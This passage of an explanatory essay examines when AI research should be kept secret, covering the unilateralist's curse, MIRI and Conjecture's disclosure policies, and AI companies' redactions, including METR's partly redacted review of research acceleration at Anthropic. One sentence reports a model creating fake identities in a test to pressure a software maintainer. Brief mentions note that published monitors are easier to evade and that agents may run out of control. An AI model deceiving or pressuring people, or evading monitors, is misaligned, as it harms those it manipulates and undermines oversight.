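
1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, *p* is about 16%, and with four people the chance of publication is about 50%. If *V* is −3, *p* is about 0.1%, and with ten people the chance is only about 1%. The curse therefore matters most when the harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it, which is probably true of most ideas for improving AI.

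The same arithmetic applies if the ten people have agreed that any of them can veto publication. Suppose the idea would do more good than harm, but each person has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. There is then a 65% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

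### Votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote avoids both problems if people make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least six of the ten wrongly approve a harmful idea is then about 1 in 7,000.

Their mistakes may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten are wrong together, perhaps because they have read the same persuasive post, and that otherwise each has a separate chance of about 5% of being wrong. Each person still makes a mistake 10% of the time, but the chances that they publish a harmful idea change a good deal:

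| Rule | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 65% | 45% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.01% | 5% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 5% |

Alignment researchers read the same forums and often work together, so they probably share many of their mistakes about AI. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one researcher publishes when the others would not, but they also make a vote much less useful. Including people from other fields in the vote would help, but it would also reveal the idea to more people.

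Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to people able to carry out a plan may be skewed, because some of those who thought the plan was bad will have stopped developing the ability to carry it out. For example, someone who avoids capabilities research for safety reasons is less likely to have thought of a way to improve an agent's memory, and so less likely to have a say in whether to publish it.

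A researcher usually can't put publication to a vote, because she doesn't know who else has the idea and can't ask without revealing it. She can still imagine how the others would vote, or demand stronger evidence before she publishes. In one version of the model, good and bad ideas are equally common, and people's errors are about as large as the differences between ideas. Someone deciding alone should publish whenever her estimate of the idea's value is above zero. If one other person could also publish, she should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with three others, above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse isn't an inherent flaw in collective action, because rational people can allow for it. But she has to guess how many others have the idea, and if she guesses too high, she will suppress useful work.

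Some people doubt that the curse is bad on balance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people sometimes bring it up to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

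They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action where other pressures already discourage it. They suspect that scientists now face little such pressure, because science rewards originality. Alignment researchers are an unusual case because publishing brings them recognition but also disapproval from some colleagues.

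### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because releasing them had a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had yet seen to worries about openness in AI research.

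MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explains the reasons. The institute wanted to understand how an AI system that people could align might work in principle, but it couldn't tell whether the answer would also help people build more capable systems. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the development of machine learning. It might take five or ten years to find out which.

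MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Many had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out how those ideas might affect capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues straight away and assess its danger only when someone wanted to release it.

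The institute thought outsiders would lose little, because its early ideas were confused and few people were interested even in the finished ones. It expected more trouble hiring, raising money and getting criticism from other researchers, but predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private work that had most excited its executive director, Nate Soares, had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He thought the work had gone too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI then spent several years exploring other options.

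The institute had less trouble with money than it had feared. It received more than $6 million in 2020 and held no formal fundraiser that winter. It kept publishing some work, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But it warned that its public work was unrepresentative, and most of its other work stayed private.

The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because MIRI had chosen a very hard problem and might have failed even if it had published its work. But secrecy makes it hard to learn from the failure. If the theory had a flaw, few outsiders could have pointed it out, and other researchers may repeat the same mistakes. Nobody can check the predicted speed-up either, because there was no similar open project to compare it with.

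People familiar with the policy disagreed about how strict it was. One said that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without any bureaucracy. Another said the secrecy was mandatory. A researcher who had worked with Soares on a private project wrote that Soares trusted his own judgement more than any argument the two of them could put into words, which made the risks hard to discuss.

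A critic later suggested that MIRI describe its harmless projects and, for the dangerous ones, give at least the hours spent and the general type of work. That would let donors judge the institute without learning any methods. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why the institute didn't publish complete lists of its output and spending.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI company founded to work on alignment, published its internal policy in 2022. It covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. This includes the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a method that someone else has already published, since that alone could draw attention to the method. The policy has three levels:

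| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

The coordinator is Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who has access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader choose the level when work begins. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. New technical work that could conceivably improve capabilities should start as secret. Before sharing a secret with someone new, a member asks the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts.

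Conjecture keeps the lists short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. Conjecture's policy is to fire anyone who leaks a secret on purpose, including senior managers, but to be lenient about honest mistakes.

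These rules prevent one optimistic employee from legitimately releasing a project, but they also let one mistaken objection keep a useful result secret. If a project has five members and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that the result stays secret. Conjecture chose to favor secrecy because a leak could be catastrophic and nobody can take back what is already public.

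One reader worried that a busy coordinator could leave a team waiting weeks for permission to consult someone who could have helped, and that a project might finish two months late as a result. The reader suggested requiring coordinators to respond extremely quickly when they are blocking a team.

The company openly acknowledged the strain on its staff, many of whom were immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. It thought lonely or stressed people were more likely to reveal secrets, so it considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project but not the details.

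Little is publicly known about how the policy worked in practice, including whether it prevented any leaks or how much useful work it held back. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still asking people to serve as trusted outsiders and planned to review the rules every quarter. The version on Conjecture's website, *Information Hazard Policy*, lists job titles instead of names for those who would replace Leahy, so someone has updated it at least once.

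### Widening circles

The two alignment researchers who listed the benefits of publishing also proposed a simpler procedure for interpretability work. An author can stop at any of four steps:

1. Send a draft to a few trusted people.
2. Post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment.
3. Put a paper in a public online archive.
4. Submit it to a major conference.

The more a result could help capabilities, the longer it should stay at the first step. The researchers considered basic discoveries about how networks work the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. Tools that detect whether a network represents something seemed safer, and further examples of a known mechanism seemed very safe. An author who is unsure should ask someone more senior.

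The procedure requires no coordinator or contract, so it is easy to adopt or ignore. Another researcher said that many people in alignment organisations already share work internally before deciding whether to release it more widely. But an author doesn't fully control how far a result spreads. One interpretability post reached a wide academic audience after its author's Twitter summary went viral. The author also decides when to move to the next step, so the curse still applies unless she listens to the people who read her draft.

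Soares said that if he had magic powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community closed to the rest of the world. Its members would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to improve capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

### Calls for silence

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, went further than any of these rules and argued that nearly all AI research could be harmful if it spread. Leake's reasons were that more people, with much more money, are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build a safe one, and that a design for safe AI is only a few mistakes away from a design for unsafe AI. Leake therefore wanted researchers to ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and thought it almost never does.

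Leake thought that drawing more attention to an idea could do harm even if the help was small or the idea was already public. Leake admitted that researchers had no good place to share work privately, and advised them to keep their ideas to themselves.

In one reply, a researcher estimated that moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed that work up by less than 10%, and added that if silence slowed safety research by half, the loss would be far greater than the gain. The figure of one half is a guess, but if the first estimate is right, the gain from slowing capabilities research this way is unlikely to be large.

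I think a stronger reply to Leake is that if alignment research is useful, we would expect it to help alignment more than it accidentally helps something else. If it isn't useful, researchers should stop doing it, whether or not they publish. Leake could answer that a little progress on a hard problem may bring a lot of progress on an easier one. That is possible, but it needs examples, and the critic had suggested that a trusted third party could safely confirm that they exist without describing them.

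Others said that people can't think well about AI while they are afraid to discuss it, and that academics would take less interest in a field that published nothing. Leake replied that the post was meant to make people weigh the harm before publishing, because many seemed to publish by default. Leake also approved of publishing most research on which goals to give an AI, such as decision theory and infra-Bayesianism. Another participant thought even infra-Bayesianism would advance AI capabilities a little.

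*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post by a different author, addresses disagreements like this. It argues that if a colleague tells you an idea in confidence, you should keep it secret even if you think the danger is imaginary. If everyone feels free to repeat whatever they personally consider harmless, people with different views will stop confiding in each other, or a secret that really is dangerous will get out.

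Under a rule this broad, a stranger could forbid you to mention something as ordinary as birds, so the author made an exception for anything you already knew or later discovered for yourself. In the comments, a critic who had misread the rule then offered a clearer wording: if someone who thinks a piece of information is dangerous tells it to you, and you wouldn't otherwise have known it before a certain date, you must keep it to yourself until that date.

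This rule addresses part of the unilateralist's curse. If a researcher tells nine colleagues her idea, ten people can publish it, but the decision remains hers if all nine follow the rule. Someone who heard Herd's memory idea from him could discuss it freely once the same idea appeared in a published paper they would have read anyway.

Critics said the rule was just ordinary confidentiality. The author replied that people treat a personal secret as belonging to whoever told them, but may feel entitled to judge for themselves whether a technical idea is dangerous. A harder problem is that a hint can steer your research towards the idea, and you may then honestly believe you found it alone, as the author acknowledged.

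### Asking for advice without causing a leak

Consulting other people improves a decision but makes the secret harder to keep. Suppose a researcher has a harmful idea and a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it. If she and two equally good judges vote, the chance that the majority wrongly chooses to publish is 2.8%. But if each colleague has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the total chance that it gets out is about 12%, slightly higher than if she had decided alone. If each has a 99% chance, the total is about 5%. The vote also makes her less likely to suppress a useful idea by mistake, so she might accept a small extra risk of a leak.

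*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* notes that researchers mostly pass documents around informally, which is hard to do safely with many people. In the discussion of Leake's post, one participant proposed a forum where members would have to declare that they were about to read a sensitive post. Its author could see who had read it, and the system would freeze the account of anyone who read suspiciously many. This would make it harder for one spy to copy everything, but a member could still take a screenshot of a single post. Another participant proposed encrypting each post for a chosen list of readers, but those readers could still share it.

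A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubts that a private forum could keep out the intelligence service of a determined government. If so, the most dangerous readers might see ideas that ordinary researchers could not. This is a serious objection to collecting many important ideas in one place, but it matters less for a single idea that three people have discussed in person, since a spy would first have to know that the idea existed.

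### Newcomers and outsiders

Rules about publishing dangerous ideas can discourage people who are unlikely to have such ideas. One newcomer to alignment wrote a post urging authors to assess how their work might affect capabilities and the risk of extreme suffering, and to show it to someone experienced if they were unsure. An established interpretability researcher replied that these questions were too hard to answer reliably even for his own work, and that he would publish fewer posts if he felt he had to show each one to a senior colleague first. He said beginners often become so anxious about doing harm that they give up.

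The newcomer later withdrew much of the advice, saying that someone so new to the field couldn't judge how dangerous research was, and that trying not to help capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. The two researchers who proposed the four steps also tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much about a first project.

People outside the trusted circle can't build on work they never see or show others what they can do. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses whether people should stop publicly describing new ways for AI to cause harm, since developers may train future models on the descriptions. The post warns that researchers without ties to major organisations would then find it harder to work on the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

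This affects more people as the field grows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. It also quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who compares outsiders' distrust of the field to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Withholding more evidence is unlikely to reduce that distrust.

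### Research too risky to publish

Some researchers would avoid the decision by choosing different projects. One interpretability researcher argued that if publishing a piece of work would do harm, its author could usually have found something more clearly useful to do. Another thought that people should often avoid such work, and that anyone who does it shouldn't stand to profit from the results. A researcher with MIRI funding said she published the vast majority of her work because she didn't pursue ideas she expected to increase risk.

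This advice works best when the danger is visible from the start, as with a project to make training faster. It also means nobody has to keep a secret for years. But MIRI adopted its policy partly because its researchers were already avoiding too many ideas, possibly including the ones they most needed. The advice also comes too late for someone like Herd, who already has the idea and can only decide whom to tell.

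## AI companies: safety reasons and commercial reasons for secrecy

Herd had little to gain by keeping his memory idea secret, but an AI company that keeps a method secret also keeps its products ahead of its rivals'. When such a company gives safety as its reason, outsiders have to ask whether it would have kept the method secret anyway.

When a company hides methods that improve capabilities, its secrecy usually doesn't show whether safety or money is the stronger motive. A company that cares only about money wants a lead over its competitors. So does a company that wants room to be careful, since in the race model the leader takes more risks when a rival is close. Both would hide the same training methods. The two companies should behave differently with information that wouldn't help a competitor, such as a test result that makes the company look careless.

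Most AI companies probably have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and a safety argument can be sound even if the company making it also profits from secrecy. The company's motive matters most when outsiders can't check the argument and have to rely on the company's judgement.

### From GPT-2 to publication delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It published a paper on the method but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, and let research groups at four American institutions study the risks. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

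Outsiders had caught up by then. Connor Leahy, later Conjecture's chief executive, was a student in Munich when he trained his own version that summer. He announced he would release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In August two graduate students at Brown University released theirs, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, but it sold no products at the time, so it had less commercial reason for secrecy than it has now.

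OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. OpenAI again gave both safety and commercial reasons when it hid o1's raw reasoning.

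Anthropic said the same month that its policy was generally not to publish work that made AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the early market. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a safety motive than its silence about methods, because the delay hurt it commercially.

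In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind, which had been unusually open, now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get papers approved for publication. The main reason the researchers gave was competition. One employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4, and a second paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which might have looked like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

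### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but in 2026 it withheld some details from the published findings. Those details were also evidence about the risk, which made them more important to the public than a training method.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received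 the unreleased models to test for itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

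METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects simply add up, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would have sped up to only 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about twelve times on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for the training run.

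### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

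According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that table, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said this left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

These items would help a competitor to very different degrees. An estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't reveal the methods behind it, but a list of bottlenecks could help a competitor decide what to work on, since it shows where a leading company is stuck and perhaps what it has already tried. The bottlenecks also matter a great deal for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that nothing it observed would prevent further acceleration, and regrets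 that readers can't see the analysis behind it.

This evidence could help a government judge how far AI will advance before a new law takes effect. If a law takes two years to pass and AI is improving at 1.3 times the old rate, the law takes effect after what would once have been 2.6 years of progress. At three times the old rate, it takes effect after six years' worth. METR's uncertainty covers that range, so the redacted evidence may matter less for estimating the rate than for judging what is causing the speedup and what comes next.

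Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), giving the same two reasons. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland called the redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

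The committee's chair replied that day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's fear of speeding up rivals is a stronger reason not to publish the report than to refuse it to a committee that would keep it private. Members of Parliament don't train language models, though if they leaked the report, it would reach people who do. But they could judge the risk from a version that kept the measurements and omitted the methods, and White gave no separate reason for refusing that.

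One withheld passage contained an estimate rather than a method. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

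The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered for policy and would hardly have helped a competitor. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

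### Secrets about cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding findings about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that US officials had responded by urging a faster switch to safer systems.

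People can act on this warning without seeing the evidence. A bank that replaces its cryptography is protected even if it doesn't know how the attack works. It only has to trust the warning enough to pay for the change, and governments that have seen the details can add to that trust. People have no comparable way to protect themselves from faster AI research, and a government that wants to respond has to know how fast the research is going and why.

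Secrecy about a cryptographic weakness can also end. If half of the remaining users switch to a secure system each year, about 3% are still exposed after five years, and publishing the attack then does much less harm. It may still do some, because an attacker who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 could use the published attack to read them, even if the sender has since switched. If messages must stay secret for decades, it may not be safe to publish for a long time.

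The secret may not last that long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but warns against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A French researcher took about two months to match the quantum circuit Google had hidden.

The safety reason is easier to believe here than in the METR case, because a company that keeps quiet about a famous attack gives up the prestige of publishing it. Anthropic has also been selective about what it withholds. On 30 November it published four papers on a different family of cryptographic systems, including a new attack that an expert panel judged not to break the current US standards. Even so, the joint statement advertises how powerful the companies' models are, and outsiders can't yet tell how serious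 the undisclosed weaknesses are.

### Testing the stated reason

A company's behavior is evidence of its motive only if a company worried about safety would behave differently from one worried about money. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two motives are equally likely. If either kind of company would hide a training method 95% of the time, hiding it leaves the estimate at 50%. If a company worried about safety would publish an embarrassing result 80% of the time, and one worried about money 30% of the time, publication raises the probability that safety is the main motive to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

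A good test is therefore whether a company also withholds things that only embarrass it. If the Financial Times's source was right about the Gemini paper, DeepMind failed this test. Anthropic's record is mixed. It let METR publish an alarming conclusion and criticism of Anthropic's August report, though it could have redacted the private details in both. But Bot Mutiny notes that midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rival could learn very little about how to build anything from a single percentage, but that percentage would show whether the company's use of computing power matched its stated priorities. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety, but a wish not to speed up competitors doesn't explain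 the decision well.

A disclosure is weaker evidence of a company's openness if the news would have come out anyway. In October, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute had run the test, so Anthropic could not have kept the result secret on its own.

Another test of a company's reasons for secrecy is whether it shares safety information with its rivals' safety teams. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily evaluated each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. The test doesn't work for the evidence Anthropic redacted, because even a company that cared only about safety might refuse to tell a competitor how to speed up its research. It works better for methods of monitoring agents or finding flaws in their behaviour. Competition law makes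 even this sharing harder, so a company that doesn't share may be following its lawyers' advice.

Outside checks are better at showing whether a company's claim is true than why it is withholding the rest. Anthropic did well to give METR data that outsiders had never seen, and METR's conclusion was not flattering. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said only that it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to balance secrecy and openness.

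Secrecy with an end date can still be commercial. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch for misuse, and completed the release after finding little. DeepMind's six-month delay was reportedly for commercial reasons, and six months may be about as long as a secret keeps its market value. A better question is what would have to change before the company published. Researchers who find a cryptographic weakness, for example, can publish once most users have switched away from the affected system. Anthropic has named no such condition for publishing the redacted evidence.

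Measurements of how a company trained its models in 2025 lose commercial value as methods change, and sooner if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic might publish its measurements after a year, or once rivals had published similar figures. Outsiders could then see how good METR's judgement had been, though too late for anyone who had to decide what to do in 2026.

### When safety research stays private

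A company worried that publication speeds up AI should be keen to publish work that mainly makes AI safer, but some people complain that companies don't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to company researchers who study rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals handle alignment training and monitoring. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that these documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for a competitor to repeat a safety measure on its own systems and find out whether it works there.

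Some safety work improves capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well may reveal how it trains models in general. A published monitor is also easier to evade. These are good reasons to leave out particular details, but they don't justify keeping whole projects private.

A more ordinary reason is that publishing takes researchers' time. Suppose three researchers need two weeks to write up a monitoring method, and the write-up saves five other companies ten researcher-weeks each. The company's six researcher-weeks save the field 50, but all of the savings go to its competitors. A company can leave such work unpublished without wanting to hide it, and it would be wrong to call that decision a safety precaution.

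Companies also leave out details of their internal rules. One critic complained that Anthropic had published only a brief description of its system for staff to report breaches of its safety policy. The critic could think of no harm in saying more, except that the system might look weak. Describing a complaints procedure doesn't help anyone build more capable AI, so the argument for withholding technical detail doesn't apply to it.

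### Reviewers, marked redactions and summary figures

A company can show trusted outsiders information that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR will have access like an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, like information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as it does.

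The reviewer then has to keep what it learns confidential. METR sorts this information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, according to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces leaks but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch a mistake.

Reviewers depend on the companies they review. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence helps, because outside scientists can then tell good evaluators from friendly ones. They would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could check its interpretation of the evidence themselves.

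METR's reviews of Anthropic differ considerably in how much readers have to take on trust. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the company's redactions by four criteria: how much they covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and the company.

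Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth was made partly for the company's own security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. On the whole, though, publishing the five would have done the company some harm without teaching the public much.

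A company can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything, so readers can't tell from the report where evidence is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions, but METR noted that it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

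For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked in October under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions.

| METR's review | What readers could not see | How much it mattered to METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage | Five marked passages | Little |
| May 2026, automated research | Internal tests, monitoring and survey data, with no marked redactions | METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate |
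| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic removed nothing from the review | No effect |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A great deal |

The earlier reviews show that Anthropic doesn't redact everything it can, and that readers can't assume from the March review that redactions are minor.

Companies can also compromise by publishing summary figures. Anthropic let METR publish its overall estimate and the benchmark trend, but apparently not its estimates of algorithmic progress. It could give such an estimate as a range, or average it over a year so that a rival couldn't match a jump to a particular experiment. Several companies could also give their figures to one organisation, which would publish only the average. An average across few companies protects them less than it seems to, because if three take part, any two that pool their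 figures can work out the third's.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators stated that, except where they said otherwise, no company had withheld anything important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers can tell when the missing details don't matter.

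Companies can also share information with each other without making it public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. Members can then warn each other about a trick that defeats a model's safeguards before criminals learn of it.

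The Forum's exchange covers much less than a full account of how each company manages risk. Cotra writes that companies have tried to share safety evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Private sharing also excludes outside scientists, who have less to gain from going faster and might balance safety and speed differently.

METR has proposed disclosure in tiers, with the most sensitive information going only to governments, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries. According to PulseAugur's summary of the proposal, METR acknowledged the risk that companies may look for fewer dangers if they have to disclose the ones they find.

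### The rules in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

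This law lets a company redact trade secrets, so the company doesn't have to invent a safety reason, and the reason it gives is more informative. If Anthropic had sorted its November redactions into trade secrets and risks to the public, readers could have seen how much weight it gave each. However, METR published its assessment under a voluntary arrangement, so the law's redaction rules probably didn't apply.

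The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, relies more on regulators. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models give their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and may redact the model reports only where national security law requires it. They also publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks, but may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

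| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The company keeps it for five years | The AI Office receives it |
| Grounds for removing details from the public version | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | Commercial sensitivity, protecting safeguards |
| Models used only inside the company | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk to a state agency, normally every three months | The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market |

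The last row matters for research acceleration because a report due at release could miss months in which a company was already using the model to help build its successor. METR's case relied partly on models that Anthropic's staff were using but that were not in public use. California's summaries cover internal use, but they go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state exempts them from its public records law.

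Byrne's request is close to the EU code, which already provides for full disclosure to a public body that has to protect commercial secrets. British committees can formally demand documents but have few ways to enforce a demand, especially against a company based abroad. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, while praising the company for allowing the investigation at all. A subpoena would give the evidence to people who could act on it, but it might make the next company less willing to let METR investigate.
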